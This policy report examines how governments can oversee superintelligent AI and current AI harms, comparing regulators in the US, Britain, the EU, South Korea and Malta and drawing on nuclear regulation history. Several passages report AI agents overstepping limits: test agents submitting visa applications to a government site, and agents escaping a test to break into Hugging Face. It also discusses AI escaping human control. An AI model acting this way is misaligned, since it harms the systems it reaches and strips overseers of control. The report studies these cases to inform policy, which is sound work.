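# Whether government institutions can govern superintelligent AI and the harms of AI already in use

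## What governments are asked to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks that used to require human thought, such as recognising patterns, making predictions and producing text. Governments have to prevent harm from the AI systems that hospitals, fire services, banks and public offices already run, while also keeping control over systems still under development, which may come to exceed human ability. Most governments also want more AI soon, because they expect it to bring economic growth and military strength. How well existing ministries, regulators, legislatures and courts can manage these demands depends partly on the technology and partly on practical matters such as staff, laws and deadlines.

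### Definitions

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, similarly defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligent AI would be a single system that did better biology than the best biologists, drafted better laws than the best lawyers, and did the same in nearly all other mental work. Nobody has shown such a system to exist.

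Near-term harm is harm from AI systems already in use or about to be: a program that reads scans and misses a tumour, or a camera system that overlooks a fire. The term refers to when the harm comes and implies nothing about its size. A small real case comes from the US State Department. Between May and August 2026, MeriTalk (2026) reported, AI agents from the company Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's website during testing. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using websites and other software as it goes.)

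A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the model Claude. All three were among the six companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. A hospital that only uses Claude is not a frontier developer.

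Claude is also a general-purpose model, meaning that people can use it for many tasks in many sectors. It can help prove a theorem, write software and summarise a patient's notes, whereas a program that detects smoke in camera images has only one use. This difference matters for government because most regulators oversee a single field, while a flaw in a general-purpose model can affect a clinic and a bank at the same time.

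### How capable AI is in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Mathematicians using AI had already solved hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

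Agents have also improved quickly at more ordinary technical work, though humans remain central to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate in the company's own AI research rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

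METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take human testers. In its original measurements, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. In November it added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that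 the models' abilities are also getting harder to measure.

AI in late 2026 surpasses nearly all people at some intellectual tasks and trails them at others, so it is not superintelligent. How far it falls short is disputed, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* presents two readings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, regards the Riemann proof as the agreed alarm signal and compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium. The other possibility is that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields, so a model could solve the hardest problem in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

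METR's results on judgment favour the cautious reading for now. They would be weaker evidence if AI began to speed up AI development, and there are signs of that. According to Newsroom America, METR found in early November that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

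### Why governments treat superintelligence as a practical matter

The case for state involvement rests mainly on security. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so a state that alone possessed it could dominate every other. A state that built it and lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rival governments therefore have a reason to interfere with such a project whether they expect it to succeed or fail, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to consider sabotage. They also warn that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, which would not require superintelligence.

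The argument about rival states depends on superintelligence being feasible and reasonably near, and some critics consider the idea of superintelligence incoherent. The argument's proponents include industry figures such as Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who is now chief AI officer at Meta. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Wang has since written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

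In Britain, more than 70 legislators from both houses of Parliament have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a law against developing superintelligence. According to a commentary in The Jakarta Post, this moves AI safety from technology policy into national security, where governments accept higher economic costs and put less trust in voluntary promises. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. President Donald Trump took a different approach in the executive order he signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It opens by refusing to stifle innovation through burdensome regulation, then turns to the "new national security considerations" that advanced AI brings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order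 treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

### The official name "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. American government documents will therefore use the term far more often than they discuss superintelligent AI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full text and describes the aim as improving public opinion of AI at a time when 71% of respondents in one poll wanted stricter guardrails.

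The order changes the term but not what it covers. It adopts the existing legal meaning of AI from the U.S. Code's *Definitions*: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Spam filters and smoke-detection software both fit that description. Arnold & Porter point out that the order doesn't amend any statute or put any duty on private companies. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, but only Congress can enact one.

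Official titles therefore do not show whether a public body works on superintelligence in the usual sense. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement and standards agency, has had a general web page on AI since 2017. The page is now called *Super intelligence*, but it still covers research, testing and standards for AI of every kind. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* notes that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests the most advanced models. The center also did this under its earlier name, CAISI.

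Usage varies even within the government. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and "AI" in half of the 12 project names in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence". California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the administration writes it as two capitalized words, so the spelling is a rough guide to whose usage a text follows.

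### Medicine and forest fires

The state's role differs greatly between medicine and forest fire management. In medicine, the state mostly licenses products that others make. For example, a company writes a program that marks possible strokes on brain scans, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether the company may sell it. The regulator can refuse if the evidence is poor. If it approves the program, a hospital can buy it for its doctors.

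In forest fire management, the state mostly buys and runs the systems. A public fire agency puts cameras on ridges, pays for software that searches the pictures for smoke, and sends a crew when the software raises an alarm. Usually no licensing body has to approve the software before it is used, so the agency's own staff must judge whether it is fit for use, as a regulator does in medicine. If the software misses a fire, the agency that chose it also has to find out why.

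### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Governments had difficulties of this kind with technologies before AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described one of them, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily steer a new technology but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and steering it has become slow and expensive.

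By the time researchers had established that leaded petrol damaged children's brains, engines and refineries all over the world depended on lead. American companies had begun selling leaded petrol in 1923, and a committee of experts told the Surgeon General in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. The United States completed its ban for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

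The ignorance in the first half of the dilemma is easy to document for AI. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put a 10% chance on anyone solving another of the Millennium problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, among the most eminent living mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If specialists misjudge their own field by two decades, a ministry is unlikely to foresee what the same models will do to hospitals or armies.

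Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and decisions that they can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. This is sound advice for a program that reads medical scans, which a hospital can switch off. It helps less with a superintelligent system that has escaped human control, because people might no longer be able to correct the mistake.

The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. A 1986 American statute let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a search warrant. Storage was expensive then, and a message left on a server for half a year looked abandoned. People soon began to keep their whole correspondence online, but Congress left the rule in place. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant.

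AI widens the gap between technology and the law. In October 2026 Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. At the rate METR measured for 2024 and 2025, the length of task the best models can complete doubles in about that time, before any legislature has seen a draft. Some laws age better than others. A general duty to sell safe products can cover a machine that no legislator imagined, while a rule that lists technical features needs constant amendment.

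Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators would still need to know which harms to prevent.

### Five requirements

To prevent a harm, a government must know what is happening, understand it, have the legal power to act, be independent enough to use that power, and act in time. Cases from outside AI show that failing to meet any one of these conditions can be enough to let the harm happen.

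To know what is happening, governments usually have to require people to report it. In many countries, doctors who diagnose measles must notify the health authorities, who can then detect an outbreak even if each doctor has seen only one case.

A government office can have the facts without understanding them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received detailed warnings about the financier Bernard Madoff for years before his fraud collapsed in 2008. Its inspector general later found that inexperienced staff had examined him without checking whether his trades had happened.

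An authority has legal power when a statute lets it do what the case requires. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. No law required the maker to test it for safety, and the Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. Congress began to require evidence of safety the following year.

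An authority is independent if it is free to use its powers even when someone influential would rather it did not. Arthur Burns, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had the legal right to raise interest rates before the 1972 election. President Richard Nixon privately pressed him to keep them low, and historians still disagree about how far Burns gave way.

Acting in time means acting before the harm is done or becomes too difficult to undo. A British factory inspector reported the danger of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not regulate it until 1931 or ban it completely until 1999. About 5,000 people a year in Britain still die from past exposure.

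## Deciding who is responsible

A government cannot learn about a harm or act on it unless some public body has that job. For most products, governments assigned the job decades ago. A medicines agency oversees drugs, for example, and an aviation authority oversees aircraft. General-purpose models are used across areas that different agencies oversee.

Governments can assign responsibility for overseeing AI in three ways. Under sector-led oversight, each sector regulator (a public body that oversees one field) applies its existing laws to AI in that field. A single AI agency would instead cover AI in every field. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, a central body supplies AI expertise and the sector regulators make the decisions.

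### One model, two customers

Suppose a developer sells the same general-purpose model to a hospital and a fire service. The hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes and rank emergency department patients. The fire service uses it to summarise calls and camera alerts and suggest where to send crews. The model sometimes leaves out a detail from the middle of a long document, such as a patient's allergy or a blocked road.

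Under sector-led oversight, the health regulator examines the ranking software if it legally counts as a medical device. The regulator may never see the summaries, because medical device law often leaves out software that only handles records. Only the fire service's own staff test what it buys, and nobody examines the model itself. When doctors notice the missing allergies, the health regulator can act on the hospital's software, but it has no duty to warn fire services and probably does not know that any of them uses the same model.

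A single AI agency would check the model and both uses, so it would have the best chance of connecting the allergy with the road. But it would need experts in emergency medicine and in how fires spread, and it would have to keep recruiting for every other field in which people use AI. Disputes would also arise over where its responsibilities end. If a brain scanner contains AI, the agency and the health regulator could each claim responsibility for it, or each leave it to the other.

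In a hub-and-spoke system, the central body tests the model, finds the flaw and tells the sector regulators. The health regulator then decides whether the software is still good enough for ranking patients. The fire service may have no equivalent regulator. The warning would then go to the managers who bought the software, and nobody could make them replace it. The central body also depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the model, unless the law lets it demand access.

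### Britain's sector regulators

Britain chose sector-led oversight in a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked regulators to apply five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions) within their own fields. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency deals with medical software, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority with banks. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law in every field. The government did not put the five principles into law, so regulators have no legal duty to follow them.

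This approach needed no new statute and left decisions with people who know their subject. It works less well where no strong regulator exists. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment, and that central government departments often have no direct regulator when they use AI to administer benefits or detect tax fraud. Fire services in England are partly covered, since an inspectorate reports on how well they perform but does not approve their software.

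Coordination among British regulators is voluntary. The regulators for competition, communications, data protection and finance work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but the medicines regulator and the fire inspectorate are not members. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, provides some central expertise. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill in Parliament by the end of 2025.

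### Federal agencies and states in America

The US federal government also leaves most AI to sector regulators. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical software, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue any company that deceives consumers, whatever technology it uses. Congress has passed no general AI law, and states have written their own. Colorado, for instance, passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take reasonable care against discrimination when they make or use AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and medical care.

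Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The Trump administration has tried to get a similar result without a new statute. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. The order called for a federal law to replace the state ones, except those on child safety, data centres, and the states' own purchase and use of AI (Payne, 2025, *White House Executive Order*). Under such a law, a state fire agency could still set conditions for the software it buys, but the state might lose its say over software in private hospitals.

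In July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comment on a statement that federal regulation already displaces laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already challenged Colorado's law in court, and in May the governor had signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. No court had ruled on the suits by then, so they did not settle who has the power to regulate AI.

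The administration argues that a company cannot reasonably follow dozens of different laws, and that start-ups suffer most. This complaint is fair when applied to paperwork and stronger when applied to general-purpose models, since a developer can hardly train a separate model for each state. But overriding state laws before Congress has written a replacement would leave many uses of AI with no specific rules. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress in September for federal safety testing, incident reporting and a ban on preempting state laws.

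Politics has since shifted in favour of state regulation. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier developers, so that it would override only weaker state laws, an approach called "floor preemption". Somebody would then have to decide which law is weaker, which is not obvious if a state requires more audits than the federal government but fewer incident reports.

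### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is the newest attempt to assign responsibility within the federal executive. Trump announced the task force on 4 October 2026, and its members adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the meeting started the 120-day clock, which therefore runs out around 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

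CNA lists three committees:

- Reporting and response, under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He is to design a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
- Critical infrastructure, under Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources office.
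- Law enforcement and responsibility, under Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman.

A separate working group under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, is following up on the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. The task force has also commissioned the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

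It will examine sectors including finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, along with biological threats and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times. Emergency services would include the fire service in the example above, but hospitals are not on that list. The final report is also to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation.

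Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be the "cop on the beat", MeriTalk reports, but his task force cannot arrest or fine anybody. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate such cases and serve as the main contact for Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The FTC and the Justice Department work under existing laws, such as those on fraud and deception, so they cannot act against a company that takes a dangerous risk without breaking one of these laws.

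The main objection to the task force stems from that gap. Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by authorization from Congress, and another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or just publicity. A president can tell federal agencies to cooperate, but can't create a new duty for companies by adopting a charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders warning AI companies that "delayed notification" will not be tolerated. Yet one of the questions in the charter is reportedly whether the law should require developers to notify the government at all. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, nobody discussed new laws or rules at the first meeting.

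The task force can at least act quickly. Clayton said that after Anthropic's test agents submitted visa applications to the State Department, officials immediately told the company to help the affected bodies patch their systems. Congress could not have responded that fast. But Anthropic's compliance depended on its willingness to cooperate or its fear of later consequences.

### The European Union's split

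The European Union has written the most detailed division of responsibility into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for AI across all sectors and divides their enforcement. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

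Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrections. It can also require a provider to withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

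The Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk". Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. The category includes software that ranks emergency patients and software that dispatches firefighters, so it covers the riskiest use by each customer in the example. It also includes AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside certification. It is less clear whether it includes a camera system that only reports smoke to a human.

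None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. The law was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission had argued that companies could not comply while the technical standards were late.

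The member states were late too. According to 高's article, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. A country that had not settled who would enforce the high-risk duties would have had difficulty enforcing them on time.

Until the delay ends in December 2027, the AI Office can act against the developer of a flawed model, but no authority can enforce the high-risk duties against the fire service's dispatch software. Medical device law still covers much of the hospital's software. The delay therefore matters most in fields that had no product regulator, where a cross-sector law has most to add.

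The Omnibus also changed how supervision is divided between Brussels and the member states. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office alone now oversees an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. If the developer sells its own dispatch tool, the AI Office therefore supervises both the tool and the model, but a national authority supervises an identical tool that a local software firm builds on the same model. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive control to report serious incidents directly to the Office. The rule spares large developers from dealing with 27 authorities, but two fire services with the same problem may have to turn to different supervisors.

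Clearly assigning responsibility also doesn't guarantee that the responsible body hears about a problem. In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

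### South Korea and Malta

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives more of the work to one ministry. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers a single law for all fields, with extra duties for "high-impact" AI. The fields listed as high-impact include health care, energy, drinking water and transport. Forest fire detection is not among them, though a presidential decree can add fields. A company must work out whether its system is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm. To avoid double regulation, the Act accepts equivalent steps taken under another law, such as the one on digital medical products.

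The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The ministry is also in charge of promoting the Korean AI industry.

Malta built an early hub-and-spoke system. Its Digital Innovation Authority audits technology, while other regulators decide when an audit is compulsory. For example, the financial regulator requires one for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app. Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) defend this division in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that governments should regulate activities, not technologies. They point out that American law has prohibited sex discrimination in lending since 1974, and that the ban applies whether a clerk or a computer turns the applicant down.

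The paper's argument works well for lending, where legislators already knew what they wanted to prevent. Several of its authors ran the authority they were describing, so their favourable account of it is unsurprising. They also set aside AI with general, humanlike ability because it did not exist. That leaves open what a sector-by-sector rule could do about a system whose dangers are not confined to one sector.

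### The case for and against a single agency

The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for central authority. The agents got out of a test at the developer before anyone had sold the system to a hospital or a fire service, so no sector regulator would have had a reason to examine it. Superintelligence, if anyone builds it, would also first exist at a developer, so a regulator that waits for a product to reach its field could act too late.

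Scarce expertise is another reason to give the work to one agency. Few people can test advanced models, and if twenty agencies compete to hire them, most will fail. Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that courts would struggle to assign blame for what complex software does, and that one expert agency should approve the riskiest kinds before sale. Consumer finance also provides a precedent for combining scattered duties. Before the 2008 financial crisis, seven American federal agencies shared the job of protecting borrowers, but it was no agency's main job. Congress moved most of this work to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in 2011.

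These are good reasons for a central regulator of frontier developers, but weaker reasons for putting the same agency in charge of every use of AI, because regulating uses requires knowledge of medicine or fire more than knowledge of AI. The agency would also need a workable definition of AI. A definition broad enough to cover spam filters would give it too much to regulate, and a narrow one would encourage companies to design around it. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Authority that would license AI companies much as the government licenses national banks. Her framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out.

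Neel Guha, Daniel Ho and colleagues made a more general criticism in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They argued that four popular tools (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) often do not fit the harms that are supposed to justify them. A register of models, for example, lets a government see who has a model but does not help a patient whose doctor relies on the model too much. They also argued that reforming a law unrelated to AI is sometimes the better remedy.

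They add that the aims of AI regulation conflict. Testing a system for racial bias requires data on people's race, which privacy rules discourage keeping. A new agency told to make AI safe, fair, accurate and private would have to trade these aims off against one another, and creating the agency does not settle how. Licensing and auditing also depend on technical standards that experts have not agreed on. Sector regulators need the same standards, so this last objection applies to them too. The argument about mismatch is harder to answer, because it means that legislators should decide which harm to prevent before deciding who should prevent it.

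Concentrating responsibility in one agency is also a political risk, because a hostile president needs to disable only that agency. A dozen regulators with their own statutes and budgets are harder to disable together. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that it would stop asking the Federal Reserve for its funding, arguing that the Federal Reserve was no longer profitable. A federal court has since held that the bureau's director must ask for the funding, according to Crowell & Moring.

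To create a single American agency, Congress would have to take powers away from existing bodies, and the committees that oversee those bodies would lose influence. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming Democratic committee leaders are already lobbying against a much smaller change, a special House panel on AI, to protect their jurisdictions.

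## Promoting AI and preventing harm in one government

A government that makes a public body responsible for AI safety must also decide what else that body does. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, for instance, enforces the country's AI law and also promotes its AI industry. A legal duty on one public body both to promote an industry and to keep it safe is called a dual mandate. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil also had dual mandates, and governments usually separated the two duties only after an accident or years of public criticism.

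### Why promotion tends to crowd out prevention

A minister whose ministry attracts a new data centre can open it in front of cameras, but when no accident happens, nobody can tell whether the ministry's inspectors prevented one.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks. Suppose there are two, and the employer wants both done but can measure only one. The worker spends t₁ hours on the measured task and t₂ on the other, and is paid *a* for each hour's worth of measured results. The burden of the work, expressed in money, is C and depends only on the total hours, so the worker's net gain is *a*·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂). Moving an hour from the second task to the first leaves C unchanged and earns the worker another *a*. Any reward for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and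 Milgrom give the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who may stop teaching creative thinking to drill what the test covers.

One remedy in the model is a fixed wage, which removes the reason to neglect the unmeasured task. Another is to put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should restrict side activities most tightly for people whose main work is hard to measure. By that logic, a government has more reason to keep safety inspectors from promoting AI than to keep trade officials from working on safety.

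The model describes government only roughly, because civil servants rarely earn a bonus for economic growth. An agency's rewards are bigger budgets, ministers' approval and good jobs for its staff later. The industry can help with all of these, for example by lobbying the legislature to fund the agency. Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation, because a favourable rule is worth a lot to each company, while its cost is spread over millions of people who hardly notice. A dual mandate makes capture harder to spot, since officials who do the industry a favour can truthfully say that the law requires them to help it.

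### The approval threshold

A simple calculation shows how much a promotional duty can change a decision. Suppose a regulator has to approve or refuse a product that will turn out to be harmful with probability p. Approving a good product gains the public B, approving a harmful one costs H, and refusing has no effect either way. The expected result of approval is (1 − p)B − pH, so approval pays when

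p < B / (B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 9, the regulator should accept a risk of up to 10%.

Suppose the regulator must also promote the industry, and in practice counts every gain three times. Its limit becomes 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. It can reach this limit without hiding any evidence or misjudging any risk. If it approves 100 products that each have a 20% chance of being harmful, the public can expect 80 gains worth 80 in total and 20 harms that subtract 180, a net loss of 100. The regulator counts the same gains as 240, so it calculates a net gain of 60.

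| Cost of a harmful product (H), with B = 1 | Limit when gains count once | Limit when gains count three times |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.9% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

As H grows, both limits fall towards zero, but the biased regulator still accepts almost three times as much risk as it should. The bias also becomes harder to detect. If each approval carries a 0.3% risk of disaster, there is a 74% chance that 100 approvals in a row will cause no disaster, so a clean record is weak evidence that the regulator is careful.

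Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions fits this calculation, since H stays small if the regulator can withdraw a harmful product in time. If the harm is irreversible, waiting becomes more valuable. A product with a 5% risk is within the 10% limit, and approving it at once has an expected value of 0.50. If a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the product is harmful, and the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth, waiting is worth about 0.86. Immediate approval then makes sense only if the risk is below about 1.1%. Real tests seldom give certainty, so this example overstates the value of waiting.

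Some people would treat H as infinite for a superintelligent system that might permanently escape human control. The limit would then be zero, and the regulator would have to refuse any system with any chance of catastrophe. But refusing can also risk catastrophe, for example if a rival state builds the same system with less care. The calculation leaves out any harm from refusal, so it cannot be used to decide such a case. It does suggest that a body with a strong interest in approval or refusal should not estimate the risks.

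### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging its use and regulating its safety, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC also developed nuclear weapons, and an NRC-sponsored history found that weapons and promotion took up most of the agency's attention and resources. In 1961 the AEC gave its regulatory staff their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners, but the commissioners remained responsible for both promotion and regulation. Critics continued to complain that the AEC's rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak.

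By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote it and regulate its safety. President Gerald Ford signed the law that October, and two agencies replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. Research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

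In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that, above all, the NRC's attitudes had to change. It reported in its overview of the agency, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" survived among key officials below the top. The NRC had been reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences, and had sometimes put the industry's convenience first.

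Other failings in the overview had less to do with promotion. Inspectors relied heavily on the companies' own records, and nobody looked systematically for warning patterns in the plants' reports. A regulator with no promotional duties can still lack information or fail to understand it. After the accident, the NRC paid much more attention to operator training, emergency planning and each plant's operating history. No American power reactor has melted down since. The accident seems to have improved safety work more than the reorganisation did.

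Some of the NRC's critics now think it became too cautious. The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, says that 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of doing so. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), safety advocates instead blame cheap natural gas, a shortage of finance and other factors outside the NRC's control. The number of reactors cannot show which explanation is right, because all of these influences were present in the same decades.

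The order made facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission, partly to supply electricity for AI, and required the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. It built on a 2024 law in which Congress told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. Taking benefits into account is reasonable, since B belongs in the calculation as much as H does. The pressure on the people doing the calculation is more worrying. Camacho reports that President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, that the White House now reviews the agency's draft rules, and that Energy Department officials sit on a board steering its reform. The NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in a year. One commissioner told Congress in May 2026 that the most experienced people had left, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

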